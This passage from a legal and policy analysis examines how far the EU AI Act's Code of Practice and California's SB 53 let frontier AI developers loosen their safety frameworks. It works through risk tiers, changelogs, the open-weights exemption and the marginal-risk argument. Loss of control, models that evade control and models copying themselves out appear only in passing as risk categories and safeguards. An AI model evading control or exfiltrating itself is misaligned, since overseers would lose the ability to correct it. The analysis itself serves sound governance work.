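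But the Code does not require the Office to approve the explanation before release, and a weak explanation does not in itself breach the Act. Under the general standards, a provider would therefore struggle to defend an extremely lax framework but could probably keep a moderately lax one. The Code sets a floor for biological risk, but nobody can say in advance exactly where it is.

### Could the standard fall if every company loosened its framework?

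The Code's glossary defines two standards that change over time. Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best "at any given point in time". The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice.

Best practice depends on what providers accept, so a group of them could lower it. If they all stopped testing models with their safety training removed, and came to agree that the results had never been very informative, the test would no longer be best practice, even if outside experts still recommended it.

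However, the definition refers to what companies accept as best, not to what they do. A company that abandons a safeguard because of its cost may still admit that it works. Anthropic, for example, no longer promises security against state-level attackers but still recommends it to the industry. The AI Office could cite such a recommendation as evidence that best practice had not changed.

The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for testing models and for modelling and estimating risk. The minimum for these tasks should mostly rise, because the state of the art includes work done outside these companies, for example by academic researchers, which makes it harder for them to lower.

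The minimum for thresholds and safeguards is less firmly fixed. Signatories must implement "appropriate" safety mitigations, and the glossary allows these to follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The recitals add that signatories will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The word "often" leaves room for a company to argue in a particular case that best practice is enough.

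A joint retreat is plausible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The Code's rule against going ahead when risks are unacceptable would still apply, because it doesn't depend on what other companies do. But the trend could affect how much risk the industry regards as acceptable, which the Code leaves companies to decide.

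### Lower duties by comparison with other models

Two provisions reduce a signatory's duties when its model is no more capable, or no more dangerous, than another model. Both have a sensible purpose, but they can lower the minimum required of the company even if its framework doesn't change.

#### The open-weights exemption

Commitment 6, on security, does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is available for free.

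Under the exemption, one company's decision can reduce another's duties. If a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model, every signatory may stop following the Code's security measures for any weaker model it has. A signatory could also exempt its weaker models by publishing a stronger one of its own. The measures would still cover the most capable closed models for as long as they stayed ahead of the open ones.

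The comparison is about capabilities in general, but a model might be weaker than an open one overall and better at biology. The Code does not explain how to compare the two in that case. The exemption appears only in the Code, while the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, so the AI Office could still object if a company left an exempt model unprotected.

#### Similarly safe models

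Appendix 2 lets a company compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. The company must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as similarly safe or safer with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

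- the company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise;
- the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

A company with such a model can skip outside evaluations of that risk and does not have to give independent evaluators access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company also does not have to update its Model Report every six months.

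Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as reference models without having gone through the Code's assessment, presumably because they had been in use without disaster. But the absence of a disaster is weaker evidence than a proper test, and a company could avoid outside evaluation of a new model by using as its reference an old one that no outsider examined closely.

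Small increases could also add up. If a company released ten successive models, each scoring 2 percent higher than the last, and used each as the reference for the next, the tenth would score about 22 percent higher than the original. The appendix does not clearly prevent this, although the company would need a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty and could not ignore other signs of growing danger. This is a bigger concern for frequent small updates than for major new models, which would normally score too high to qualify.

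### Is the minimum above or below current practice?

Caroli and Uuk claim that the rules largely reflect existing practice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has twice compared the Code's measures with companies' published policies, which allows a rough check of that claim.

#### Which risks companies covered

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute examined eight companies, five of which had published a framework. The table shows how those five treated the Code's specified risks.

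| Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Covered | Partly, through automated AI research | Under study | No commitments |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; the rest under study | Partly, through AI self-improvement | Covered | Not tracked |
| Google DeepMind | Covered | Covered in an exploratory way | Covered | Covered |
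| Meta | Chemical and biological | Not among its most urgent risks | Covered | Not among its most urgent risks |
| xAI | Under malicious use | Covered | Under malicious use | No separate category |

Of the five companies, only Google DeepMind covered all four risks in its voluntary framework. The Code's list of required risks therefore went beyond the other four companies' frameworks. This supports Campos's complaint about cherry-picking and partly contradicts the idea that the Code only wrote down what companies were already doing. Meta is not bound by the list because it didn't sign the Code.

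#### Thresholds and safeguards

The institute's July 2026 index covered nine companies and used evidence from before 3 June. Its staff collected public documents, and five companies answered a survey. A panel of seven experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every subject. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Mistral, which has signed the Code but had published no framework, received an F.

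These grades reflect the experts' own standards, not compliance with the Code. The Future of Life Institute gave the panel the Code's requirements as background. It also relied mostly on public information, and Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework that outsiders haven't seen.

According to the descriptions behind the grades, OpenAI's thresholds were mostly qualitative, and the company did not clearly connect them to particular tests. Google DeepMind's were all qualitative. Meta had set benchmark scores for cyber risk but no specific thresholds for chemical and biological risk. Anthropic's compliance document contained two qualitative tiers for each of the four specified risks.

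Whether these frameworks meet the Code's minimum therefore depends heavily on what "measurable" means. If it means that a tier needs a number, most of the leading companies fell short in 2026 and would have to make their frameworks more precise. If it means only that testers can judge whether a model has reached the tier, the companies probably complied, and could make their thresholds considerably vaguer or higher before breaking the rule.

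xAI had the opposite problem. It set numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risk and for loss of control, but did not connect them to specific safeguards. The Code requires a description, at least in general terms, of the safeguards a company would need at each tier. On this point xAI's published framework, which dates from August 2025, contained less than the Code requires.

#### Security and the decision to go ahead

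The Code may require stronger security than some voluntary frameworks do. Google DeepMind recommended a level it calls SL2+ for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and RAND's security level 3 only for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The attackers described in the Code are similar to those that level 3 is meant to stop. The difference may be smaller in practice, because signatories can phase in protections as a model's capabilities grow, and Google DeepMind's actual security may exceed its recommendation.

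The Future of Life Institute's earlier comparison also found that companies decide whether to release a model in different ways. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. xAI did not explain clearly how it decides, and argued that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies.

The Code does not specify whether a company may count a product's benefits when deciding if a risk is acceptable. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and a product's usefulness reduces neither. A company might still argue that the benefits make a given risk more acceptable. The Code does not clearly rule this out if the company can justify it, because each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria.

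The Code thus goes further than much published practice in its rules on which risks to cover, outside testing and who is responsible for managing risk, but not clearly on how dangerous a model can be before safeguards apply. A company that wanted to weaken its framework within the rules would have the most room to do so in setting its thresholds for safeguards.

### How the open terms could become firmer

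The Commission could reduce this freedom without rewriting the Code, because signatories agree in the chapter's recitals to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. The experts who chaired the drafting urged the Office to issue guidance continually as the technology developed.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how precise a tier could be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer. One cyber tier in the August 2025 version covers models that can carry out damaging attacks on their own for no more than human experts would cost. A model reaches this tier if it can succeed half the time at challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The developer must have security at RAND's level 3 before developing such a model. Before releasing it, the developer must also set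 up identity checks for users who want its advanced cyber abilities.

An outsider could test whether a model had reached this tier. But METR notes that the Code does not prescribe the example's tiers or safeguards and that developers are free to choose others, so a company could replace eight hours with eighty. In the November version, METR adds that it does not consider the example state of the art or believe that the example reduces risks to acceptable levels. So a document that evaluation specialists wrote to follow the Code may still fall short of the Code's general standards.

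METR also reads Commitment 1 as requiring companies to meet and exceed best practice. If the AI Office adopted this reading and published examples of best practice, it would be easier to show that a framework was too weak.

The Commission has begun to clarify other parts of the chapter. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, deals with Commitment 8, on who inside a company manages systemic risk. The Code requires "clear responsibilities" for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring how the company manages them, and checking that its methods are adequate. The report interprets these terms by their wording, context and purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into a detailed checklist.

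The AI Office also held a workshop on what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent, and presented the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Both documents concern people and procedures and do not address where a company should set its tiers.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that the companies partly wrote and that are hard to compare. Companies decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She suggests a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible while leaving them to the companies.

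Her complaint is somewhat too broad for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria and keep a record of key decisions, which the Office can request. But companies can present these decisions in different ways, and much of the material is never published. A common format would let the Office compare the strict and lax frameworks from the example and ask one company why its tier was three times as high as the other's.

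The Commission could interpret tiers the same way it interpreted responsibilities. It would read the glossary's wording in the context of the duty to estimate harm and in light of the aim of keeping risks acceptable. Comparing AI with other industries would be harder, because some of them have a numerical limit on accidents. To give AI companies a similar limit, the Commission would have to decide how much help with a biological weapon a model may provide.

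## What a provider must do when it revises its framework

A signatory that sets its own risk tiers can change them later. The Code requires it to record and explain each change and show the new version to the AI Office, but does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

### One revision from start to finish

A signatory can revise its framework whenever it considers this appropriate. It must also review the framework regularly, in what the Code calls a framework assessment, and make any necessary update without undue delay. Measure 1.3 of the Code, in the copy published by Zacherl, requires an assessment every 12 months, counted from the day the signatory puts a model on the market. The signatory must act sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or its own adherence to it, or will do so. The Code gives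 three examples of such grounds:

- the company is going to develop models differently, and can foresee that this will make the risks of at least one model unacceptable;
- a serious incident or near miss, involving its own or a similar model, suggests that the risks of one of its models are not acceptable;
- the risks of a model have changed materially, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective.

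Suppose a company releases a model on 1 June 2026, and its first assessment is due by 1 June 2027. In January 2027, criminals use a rival's similar model in a serious cyberattack, and the company realises that its own model could probably have helped them just as much. It therefore has to bring the assessment forward.

The assessment has two parts. In the adequacy check, the company considers whether its framework suits the risks of its models, as it develops and sells them now and expects to over the next 12 months. In the adherence check, it considers whether it has followed the framework since the last assessment. In this case, the company finds that its cyber safeguards are too weak and that it skipped a scheduled test in the autumn. It must record that it skipped the test and why. If it sees a risk of further lapses, it must also plan how to prevent them.

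The company then writes a new version with stronger cyber safeguards. In the same version it raises its first tier for biological risk, which is unrelated to the cyberattack. The Code allows both changes in one update. Every update, however small, needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed.

Next, the company must confirm the new version by obtaining the approvals its own governance procedures require. The framework must describe this process, but the Code does not specify who has to approve a revision. One company might require a board vote, while another might require only an executive's signature. The company must give the AI Office unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. If it confirms the update on Monday 1 March 2027, the deadline is Monday 8 March.

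The provider does not have to send the assessment, because Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates. The Office can ask for the assessment, since the records that a signatory must keep under Measure 10.1 probably include it. The Office would therefore learn from the changelog that the biological tier had gone up, but it might have to ask for the assessment to learn about the skipped test.

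### What the Code does not require

A provider does not need the AI Office's approval to revise its framework. It confirms the new version first and shows it to the Office afterwards. During the drafting, providers resisted anything that resembled a licence. The European AI Office's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) notes their fear that submitting a Model Report might imply that they needed approval before release, so the drafters made the report due when the model reaches the market, not before.

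There is also no clear waiting period before a revision applies. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but this rule appears in the measure on creating a framework, and the measure on updating one has no equivalent. If the rule also covers revisions, a company that confirmed a new version on 1 March could not rely on it for a model released before 15 March. If it doesn't, the company could revise its framework the day before a launch. The first reading makes more sense, because the deadline would achieve little if a company could rewrite the framework after meeting it. Even so, the rule would only require the company to confirm the revision at least two weeks before the launch.

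No clause in the Code forbids a company from loosening its framework. A company does not have to carry out an assessment before it loosens a commitment, and the Code does not list a plan to loosen one among its examples of grounds for an assessment. The section on updates in METR's example framework closely follows the Code's wording and also contains no promise against loosening.

The Code's rules are stricter for removing a safeguard from a model already in use than for dropping a promised one. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, it must update the Model Report and complete a full new risk assessment before releasing the change. Switching off a filter that blocks dangerous biological questions could well trigger this requirement, but deleting a promise to put the same filter on a future model would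 not.

### The duty to stay state of the art

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art". A revision that took a framework below that level would breach the Code, even if the signatory fully explained it in the changelog. A signatory whose framework exceeds the state of the art can still weaken it to that level, because the measure sets only a minimum.

The company must also record why it chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one, if it relies on that choice to comply with the Code. Suppose it replaces a long laboratory trial with a set of exam questions and maintains that its testing is still state of the art. The AI Office could ask for the written justification and compare it with the reasons the company had given for the trial. The company could defend the change if research had shown the questions to be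 just as informative, but would find it harder to justify if it had only wanted to save time.

The same measure requires signatories to keep the information in their frameworks up to date, which can oblige a company to weaken its framework. A framework has to describe both the measures a company has implemented and those it plans, so a company that cancels a planned security project has to revise the document to match its weaker plans. The Office could object to the plans if they fall below the state of the art or leave the risk unacceptable, but it could not object to the company recording them accurately.

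### Changing a commitment before it applies

Measure 1.2 requires a signatory to implement its framework, so a signatory that ignores a commitment in its framework breaches the Code. It may be able to avoid the breach by changing the commitment first.

Suppose the company's framework requires identity checks on the users of any model that reaches its second cyber tier. Tests in February show that its next model, due on 22 March, will reach that tier. If the company releases the model without the checks, it breaks its framework and has to record this in its next assessment. But it can release the model without the checks and still follow its framework if it raises the tier on 1 March. Even the stricter reading of the two-week rule would not prevent this.

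The European AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) might have given the Office a better argument against this, because it would have required signatories to compare each model's risks with their "pre-defined" acceptance criteria. METR notes that the final Code dropped this requirement. The final text still requires companies to put their criteria in the framework, but it does not explicitly require them to judge a model by the criteria that applied when they tested it.

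The Office's best remaining argument relies on Measure 4.2, which bars a company from going ahead when risks are unacceptable and also covers risks it can foresee will soon become unacceptable. In the example, the company could foresee this in February under the criteria it then had. Raising a tier is not one of the remedies the measure lists, and it makes nobody safer. The Code's aim of mitigating risk supports this argument.

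The company could reply that the tests had shown the old tier to be too low. If it had evidence for this, such as skilled testers being unable to turn the model's help into a working attack, the revision would correct a mistake and the Code should allow it. If the company had no such evidence, the Office would have a strong case that it had redefined a risk it was supposed to reduce.

The forecast in the framework would help the Office judge the timing. If the company had forecast in January that it would reach the second tier in spring, and then raised that tier in March, the Office could see that the company had changed the rule shortly before it expected the rule to apply. That would be a good reason to ask questions, but suspicious timing is not in itself a breach of the Code.

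### Who would find out

The AI Office should hear of every change to the text within days, but the public may not. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of their framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would make their safeguards easier to defeat. A company doesn't have to publish a summary at all if all its models qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

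The measure does not set a deadline for publication or require the company to publish its changelog. A company could truthfully summarise its policy as "we apply additional safeguards when a model reaches a defined threshold" both before and after raising the threshold. Outside researchers might argue that publishing the exact threshold is necessary because they need it to check whether it is reasonable. The company could reply that the AI Office already has the full text and can check the threshold. The Office has to keep what it receives confidential, so it would not normally publish the change itself.

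Even a published changelog may not show whether a framework has been weakened. One entry in the changelog of METR's example framework reads "Edited risk tiers and associated mitigation measures". METR adds details and a link to a line-by-line comparison, but without these a reader could not tell whether the tiers had become stricter or looser. The Code does not require a line-by-line comparison, but the AI Office can make one because it receives each version in full.

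A company could make some changes without the Office or the public knowing. A framework only has to describe safeguards at a high level, so the company may keep the details in internal documents. Suppose it promises "strict limits on access to model weights" in its framework, and defines this in an internal standard as access for no more than 50 employees. It can then raise the number to 500 without changing the framework or adding an entry to the changelog. It might have to disclose the change in its next Model Report, which must describe the security measures it has implemented. It normally has to update that report at least every six months for its most capable models.

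| What the company does | When the AI Office learns of it | When the public learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Raises a tier in its framework | Within five business days of confirming the change | If the company publishes a sufficiently detailed summary |
| Loosens an internal standard | Perhaps from the next Model Report | Probably never, unless someone leaks it |
| Ignores a commitment | If it asks for the assessment or an employee reports the breach | Probably never, unless someone leaks it |

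### How the drafters changed the rules on updates

The Code's three drafts appeared on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The second draft came closer than the final Code does to requiring that frameworks only get stronger. Measure 4.6 of that draft would have committed signatories to "improving over time the effectiveness of their Framework in mitigating systemic risks".

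| Subject | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | More effective over time | At least state of the art |
| Adequacy check | At least every six months | At least every 12 months |
| Adherence check | Six months after a model's release | At least every 12 months |
| Sent to the AI Office | The framework and the adequacy check | The framework only |
| Explanation of changes | No changelog | Changelog of how and why |
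| Publication | The framework, with redactions | A summary, if necessary |

Measure 4.6 would have let a company drop one commitment if it strengthened others enough to compensate, because the measure concerned the effectiveness of the framework as a whole. The draft also specified that a framework did not have to be the most thorough or the most conservative to follow the state of the art. Still, the AI Office could have asked a company to show that its new version would reduce risk better than the old one, whereas under the final Code it can only ask whether the new version is good enough.

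The second draft also included performance indicators. One was that a framework should be comparable in rigour, breadth and depth to those of other providers with similar risks. Another was that providers should publish new versions within 15 working days of sending them to the Office. The third draft dropped all the indicators and required publication only "where necessary".

According to an explanatory note in the second draft, providers had objected that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The drafters first responded by allowing more redactions, and later texts relaxed the publication requirement further. METR lists reduced public transparency among the changes between the third draft and the final Code.

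The changelog is the main improvement on the second draft. Without it, the Office would have received each new version with no explanation. The third draft also aimed to make the Code's measures "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention". The rules on revisions only partly achieve this, because a company can still make a convenient change as long as it explains it.

### California's rule on material changes

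California requires companies to tell the public directly about revisions to their frameworks. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies its framework rules to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

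Each of these developers must write, publish and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

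The law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. A developer could therefore treat a small but important wording change as immaterial. The Code avoids this problem by requiring a changelog for every update.

The 30-day deadline also allows a provider to release a model before publishing the change to its framework. If the company in the earlier example raised its cyber tier on 1 March, it would have until 31 March to publish the change, nine days after releasing the model. Until then, its website could still show the stricter version.

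Exploiting this gap is risky because SB 53 also bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. If the company claimed on 22 March to have followed its framework, without mentioning that it had just changed it, readers would compare the claim with the old version and probably be misled. A careful company would therefore publish the revised framework no later than it releases the model.

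SB 53 places few limits on what a revised framework can contain. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security and outside assessment, but the law sets no minimum level of protection for any of them. It also does not specify how well a developer must justify the revision. The law covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control, so it would not require a company to disclose that it had dropped its commitments on harmful manipulation.

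*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes the thinking behind California's law. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain the means to check their claims. As it puts the law into practice, California must decide how detailed a framework has to be. That decision will affect how much the publication rule can reveal, because a developer with a vague framework can change its practice considerably without changing the text.

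The report adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois. If other states copy the duty to publish changes but set no minimum for safeguards, it will be easier to see when developers weaken their frameworks, but there will still be little to stop them.

### Which law makes weakening visible, and which makes it hard

| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Every update | Material modifications |
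| Who receives the new text | The AI Office | The public |
| Deadline | Five business days after confirmation | 30 days |
| Redactions | None | Allowed, with an explanation |
| Reasons | In a changelog | In a published justification |
| Minimum standard | State of the art and acceptable risk | None |
| If the company breaks its framework | It breaches the Code, but not necessarily the AI Act | It breaches the law |

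When a developer weakens its framework, the public can see the change more easily in California than in the EU. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) draws a similar contrast for reports on individual models, which developers must publish in California but give to regulators in the EU. The AI Office learns more, and sooner, than the public does in either place, but whether any action follows depends on the office's own staff.

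The Code makes it harder to weaken a framework, at least for companies that have signed it. The Office can object that a new version falls below the state of the art or leaves a risk unacceptable. California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty when a developer breaks its framework, which is a more direct sanction than the EU has. But a developer can avoid that penalty by changing its framework before breaking it, provided it publishes the change and a justification.

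Many of the leading developers fall under both the EU's and California's rules, and each set partly makes up for a weakness in the other. A company that loosens a commitment on catastrophic risk may have to justify the change publicly under California's rules and explain it to the AI Office in a changelog. If it gives the public a safety reason and the Office a commercial one, the Office will be able to see the discrepancy.

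## Would the EU rules have blocked the changes already made?

If six of the changes developers made in 2025 and 2026 had been made to their Code frameworks, the Code would have forbidden one and allowed two. The other three are debatable, two of them because the Code does not settle whether a company may excuse a risk by pointing to its rivals.

These verdicts are hypothetical, since no authority or court has ruled on any of the points. OpenAI made its two changes in April 2025, and Anthropic introduced its new security standard in May, before the Commission published the Code and before the duties applied. The other three changes are in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026. The duties applied by then, but the policy was voluntary, and Anthropic wrote in it that it would deal with any further legal requirements "through separate documents". Both companies would probably have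 worded their documents differently for a regulator.

A change is "forbidden" here if no reasonable reading of the Code permits it, and "arguable" if one reasonable reading permits it and another doesn't. It is "allowed" if the AI Office could object only under general standards, such as the duty to keep a framework state of the art. A forbidden change would breach the Code but not necessarily the Act.

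### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

Measure 2.1 makes every signatory cover the four specified systemic risks, harmful manipulation among them, and Measure 4.1 requires capability tiers for each.

OpenAI could reply that it now handles the problem through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Those are safeguards, but the Code also requires risk tiers, scenarios and tests. OpenAI also couldn't rely on its five criteria for deciding which risks to track, because a signatory can't use its own test to exclude a risk the Code specifies.

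A better defence is that persuasion differs from harmful manipulation. The copy of the Code published by Zacherl defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that writes a convincing essay does not necessarily manipulate anyone in this sense. A company could therefore replace a broad persuasion category with a narrower one for manipulation. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had neither, so the Code would have forbidden the change.

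OpenAI had some warning, because the second draft of the Code, which the European AI Office had published four months earlier, listed large-scale manipulation among five risks that every signatory would have to cover. The final text dropped large-scale illegal discrimination and kept the other four.

Fixing the breach would have required little of OpenAI. It would have had to add a tier for manipulation and run the tests, but it could have set the tier well above anything its models could do. The Code would not have required it to restore the old rule against releasing a model rated above "medium".

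### Anthropic's narrower insider standard

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped promising protection against employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Measure 6.1 requires signatories to specify in a Security Goal which attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders.

The AI Office would have a strong case for finding a breach. The glossary defines insider threats by their access to sensitive resources, and its examples include senior managers and senior researchers. An appendix requires background checks on anyone who has, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. Anthropic left out almost exactly this group, so its goal covers only the employees least able to steal a model and does little to serve the measure's purpose.

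Anthropic would point out that the Code's glossary defines outside attackers by headcount, budget and time frame, but sets no level of skill or resources for insiders. A goal limited to employees who can't reach the weights does cover some insider threats, because those employees may still have access to other sensitive resources. The appendix's measures against insiders are also modest: background checks, staff training, isolating models so that they can't copy themselves out, and checking training data for tampering. Anthropic could do all of this without promising to stop an engineer who is authorised to handle the weights.

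The second draft would have made a breach easier to prove, because it tied protection against both outsiders and insiders to level 3 of RAND's security scale. Campos was right that the final Code asks for protection against insiders, but it doesn't specify how much. Whether the change breaches the Code is therefore arguable, and the AI Office has the better argument.

### Anthropic's removal of escalating safety levels

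Anthropic's old policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond what its models could then do. Williams and Freund explain that the new policy does so only for the next level. Measure 4.1 would have allowed this change, because it requires only one tier that the model has not reached.

The AI Office could object to the thresholds that remain. Tiers must be measurable, and Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has reached one. That would be a fair objection to a Code framework, but it concerns how precisely the company defines its tiers, not how many it has. The AI Office could also object to the lack of any threshold for cyber offence or manipulation, which would breach the Code for the same reason as OpenAI's omission.

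The rules therefore allow removing the further levels. The second draft would have given companies slightly less freedom. It required a company to set a tier at which each risk became unacceptable, at least without safeguards, and to justify where it put that tier. The company also had to describe safeguards for each tier or admit that none yet existed. Such an admission would have been more informative than Anthropic's undefined ASL-4.

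### Anthropic's recasting of security against states

Measure 6.1 requires a Security Goal to cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors", given the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. It does not name states, so Anthropic could leave them out of the goal if it did not expect them to attack.

Its own policy would make that position harder to defend. Version 3.0 recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4 to the whole industry for models that can automate the work of large research teams, and suggests that models able to help with new kinds of biological weapons would probably need it too. A company that gives this advice presumably expects states to try to steal such models. The AI Office could cite the recommendation to argue that the goal must include protection against states at least by the time a model crosses either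 threshold.

Until then, Anthropic has a good answer. Measure 6.2 lets a signatory phase in protection as capabilities grow, and a recommendation about future models doesn't show that states are an expected threat to current ones. The change is allowed for now, but would become open to dispute as a model approached the threshold.

The final Code is somewhat stricter here than the second draft, which only encouraged companies to aim for level 4 if they expected attacks by states. Under the final text, a company that expects such attacks must include them in its goal and take appropriate measures to meet it. This gives the company a reason not to record the expectation. The AI Office would still have some evidence, because a Model Report must explain how far the company's security matches relevant guidance, of which the Code gives RAND's report as an example.

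### Can a risk be acceptable because competitors pose it too?

The two remaining changes let a company go ahead partly because of what its rivals do. Whether the Code permits this depends on whether a signatory may consider only its model's marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to that already posed by other companies' models.

An example with invented numbers shows why the question matters. Two companies sell equally capable models with no safeguards against biological misuse. The chance of a serious attack is 4 percent a year if either or both models are on the market, and zero if neither is. If company A withdraws its model, attackers use B's and the chance stays at 4 percent, so A's marginal risk is zero. The same is true for B. Each company could call its risk acceptable, although together they have raised the chance of an attack from zero to 4 percent.

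Companies make the argument in two forms. The simpler is that the help a model gives is already available elsewhere. Microsoft, a signatory of the Code, considers in its framework how much a model adds to existing tools and information, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this for making Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. It scores Microsoft 10 percent on showing that its thresholds and safeguards keep risk at a tolerable level.

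The other form, which Anthropic mainly relies on in version 3.0, is strategic. A company that stops may let less careful rivals take the lead, even if the same danger doesn't yet exist elsewhere.

#### The case for counting rivals

Several passages in the Code's safety chapter compare a model with what already exists, although the chapter does not use the term "marginal risk" or define an acceptable risk. The specified risk of biological attack includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. A model that gives attackers only what they can already get for free arguably lowers no barrier. Measure 3.1 suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market, and Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to consider the results of its analysis when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

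Article 55 also refers to systemic risks "at Union level". A company could argue that the relevant measure is the EU's total exposure, and that this doesn't fall if a rival immediately fills the gap.

The experts who chaired the drafting did not discuss rivals' risks in the statement they published with the Code, but they did ask the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". On that view, the law would already judge danger partly by comparison with other models, because a model can stop being covered when better ones appear, even though it is no safer than before.

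A more general argument comes from safety regulation. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk to the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, a company does not have to adopt a safeguard whose cost far exceeds its benefit. A filter is less useful if attackers can easily switch to another model, so rivals' behaviour could affect which safeguards are reasonable.

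#### The case against

The Act's definition of its most capable class of models suggests that a risk is not acceptable just because rival models pose it too. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the law is written to cover a model that only equals its rivals. If equal danger made a risk acceptable, only the company with the most advanced model would have to mitigate its risks.

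The Code lets a signatory benefit from a comparison by treating a new model as similarly safe to a reference model, but it attaches conditions. A rival's poorly protected model could not serve as the reference, because the company would have reason to think its risks unacceptable. If the rival's model were closed, the company would also rarely know enough about it. Even a successful comparison only reduces the company's testing and reporting. These limits would make little sense if a company could justify a release by pointing to a competitor's dangerous model.

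The security rules exempt models weaker than an open-weight model, so the drafters evidently knew how to write an exception for dangers that already exist elsewhere. They did not write one into Measure 4.2, which forbids going ahead when a risk is unacceptable, and this supports the same conclusion.

The European AI Office's second draft made similarly limited use of comparisons. The amount of evidence a company had to collect depended partly on uncertainty about "how much risk a given model adds". A company could write a less detailed Model Report if its model was well behind the state of the art and much like others on the EU market. The draft's preamble allowed lighter measures for models similar to ones that companies had already deployed safely, with appropriate safeguards. But the draft's rules on when to stop did not mention competitors.

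Finally, judging only marginal risk would defeat the Code's aim of mitigating systemic risks. In the example above, it would leave the entire 4 percent in place, with neither company responsible for it.

#### Two different answers

The Code treats, or at least should treat, the two forms of the argument differently. A company can reasonably compare its model with material that nobody can withdraw, such as textbooks and open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If the model provides nothing beyond that material, it seems to add little harm. A rival's closed model is a weaker comparison because the rival could still fix or withdraw it.

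Measure 7.2 requires a company's Model Report to list the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. For a company that relies on such a comparison, an obvious one is that the rival improves its safeguards. If that happened, the company would have to update the report and complete a full new risk assessment, so its right to keep selling the model would depend on the rival's decisions.

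The strategic form has almost no support in the text. If a pause would let reckless companies take the lead, that is a reason to accept the danger of releasing a model, but it does not make the model any less likely to cause harm. Measure 4.2 has no provision for weighing the risk of releasing a model against the risk of falling behind.

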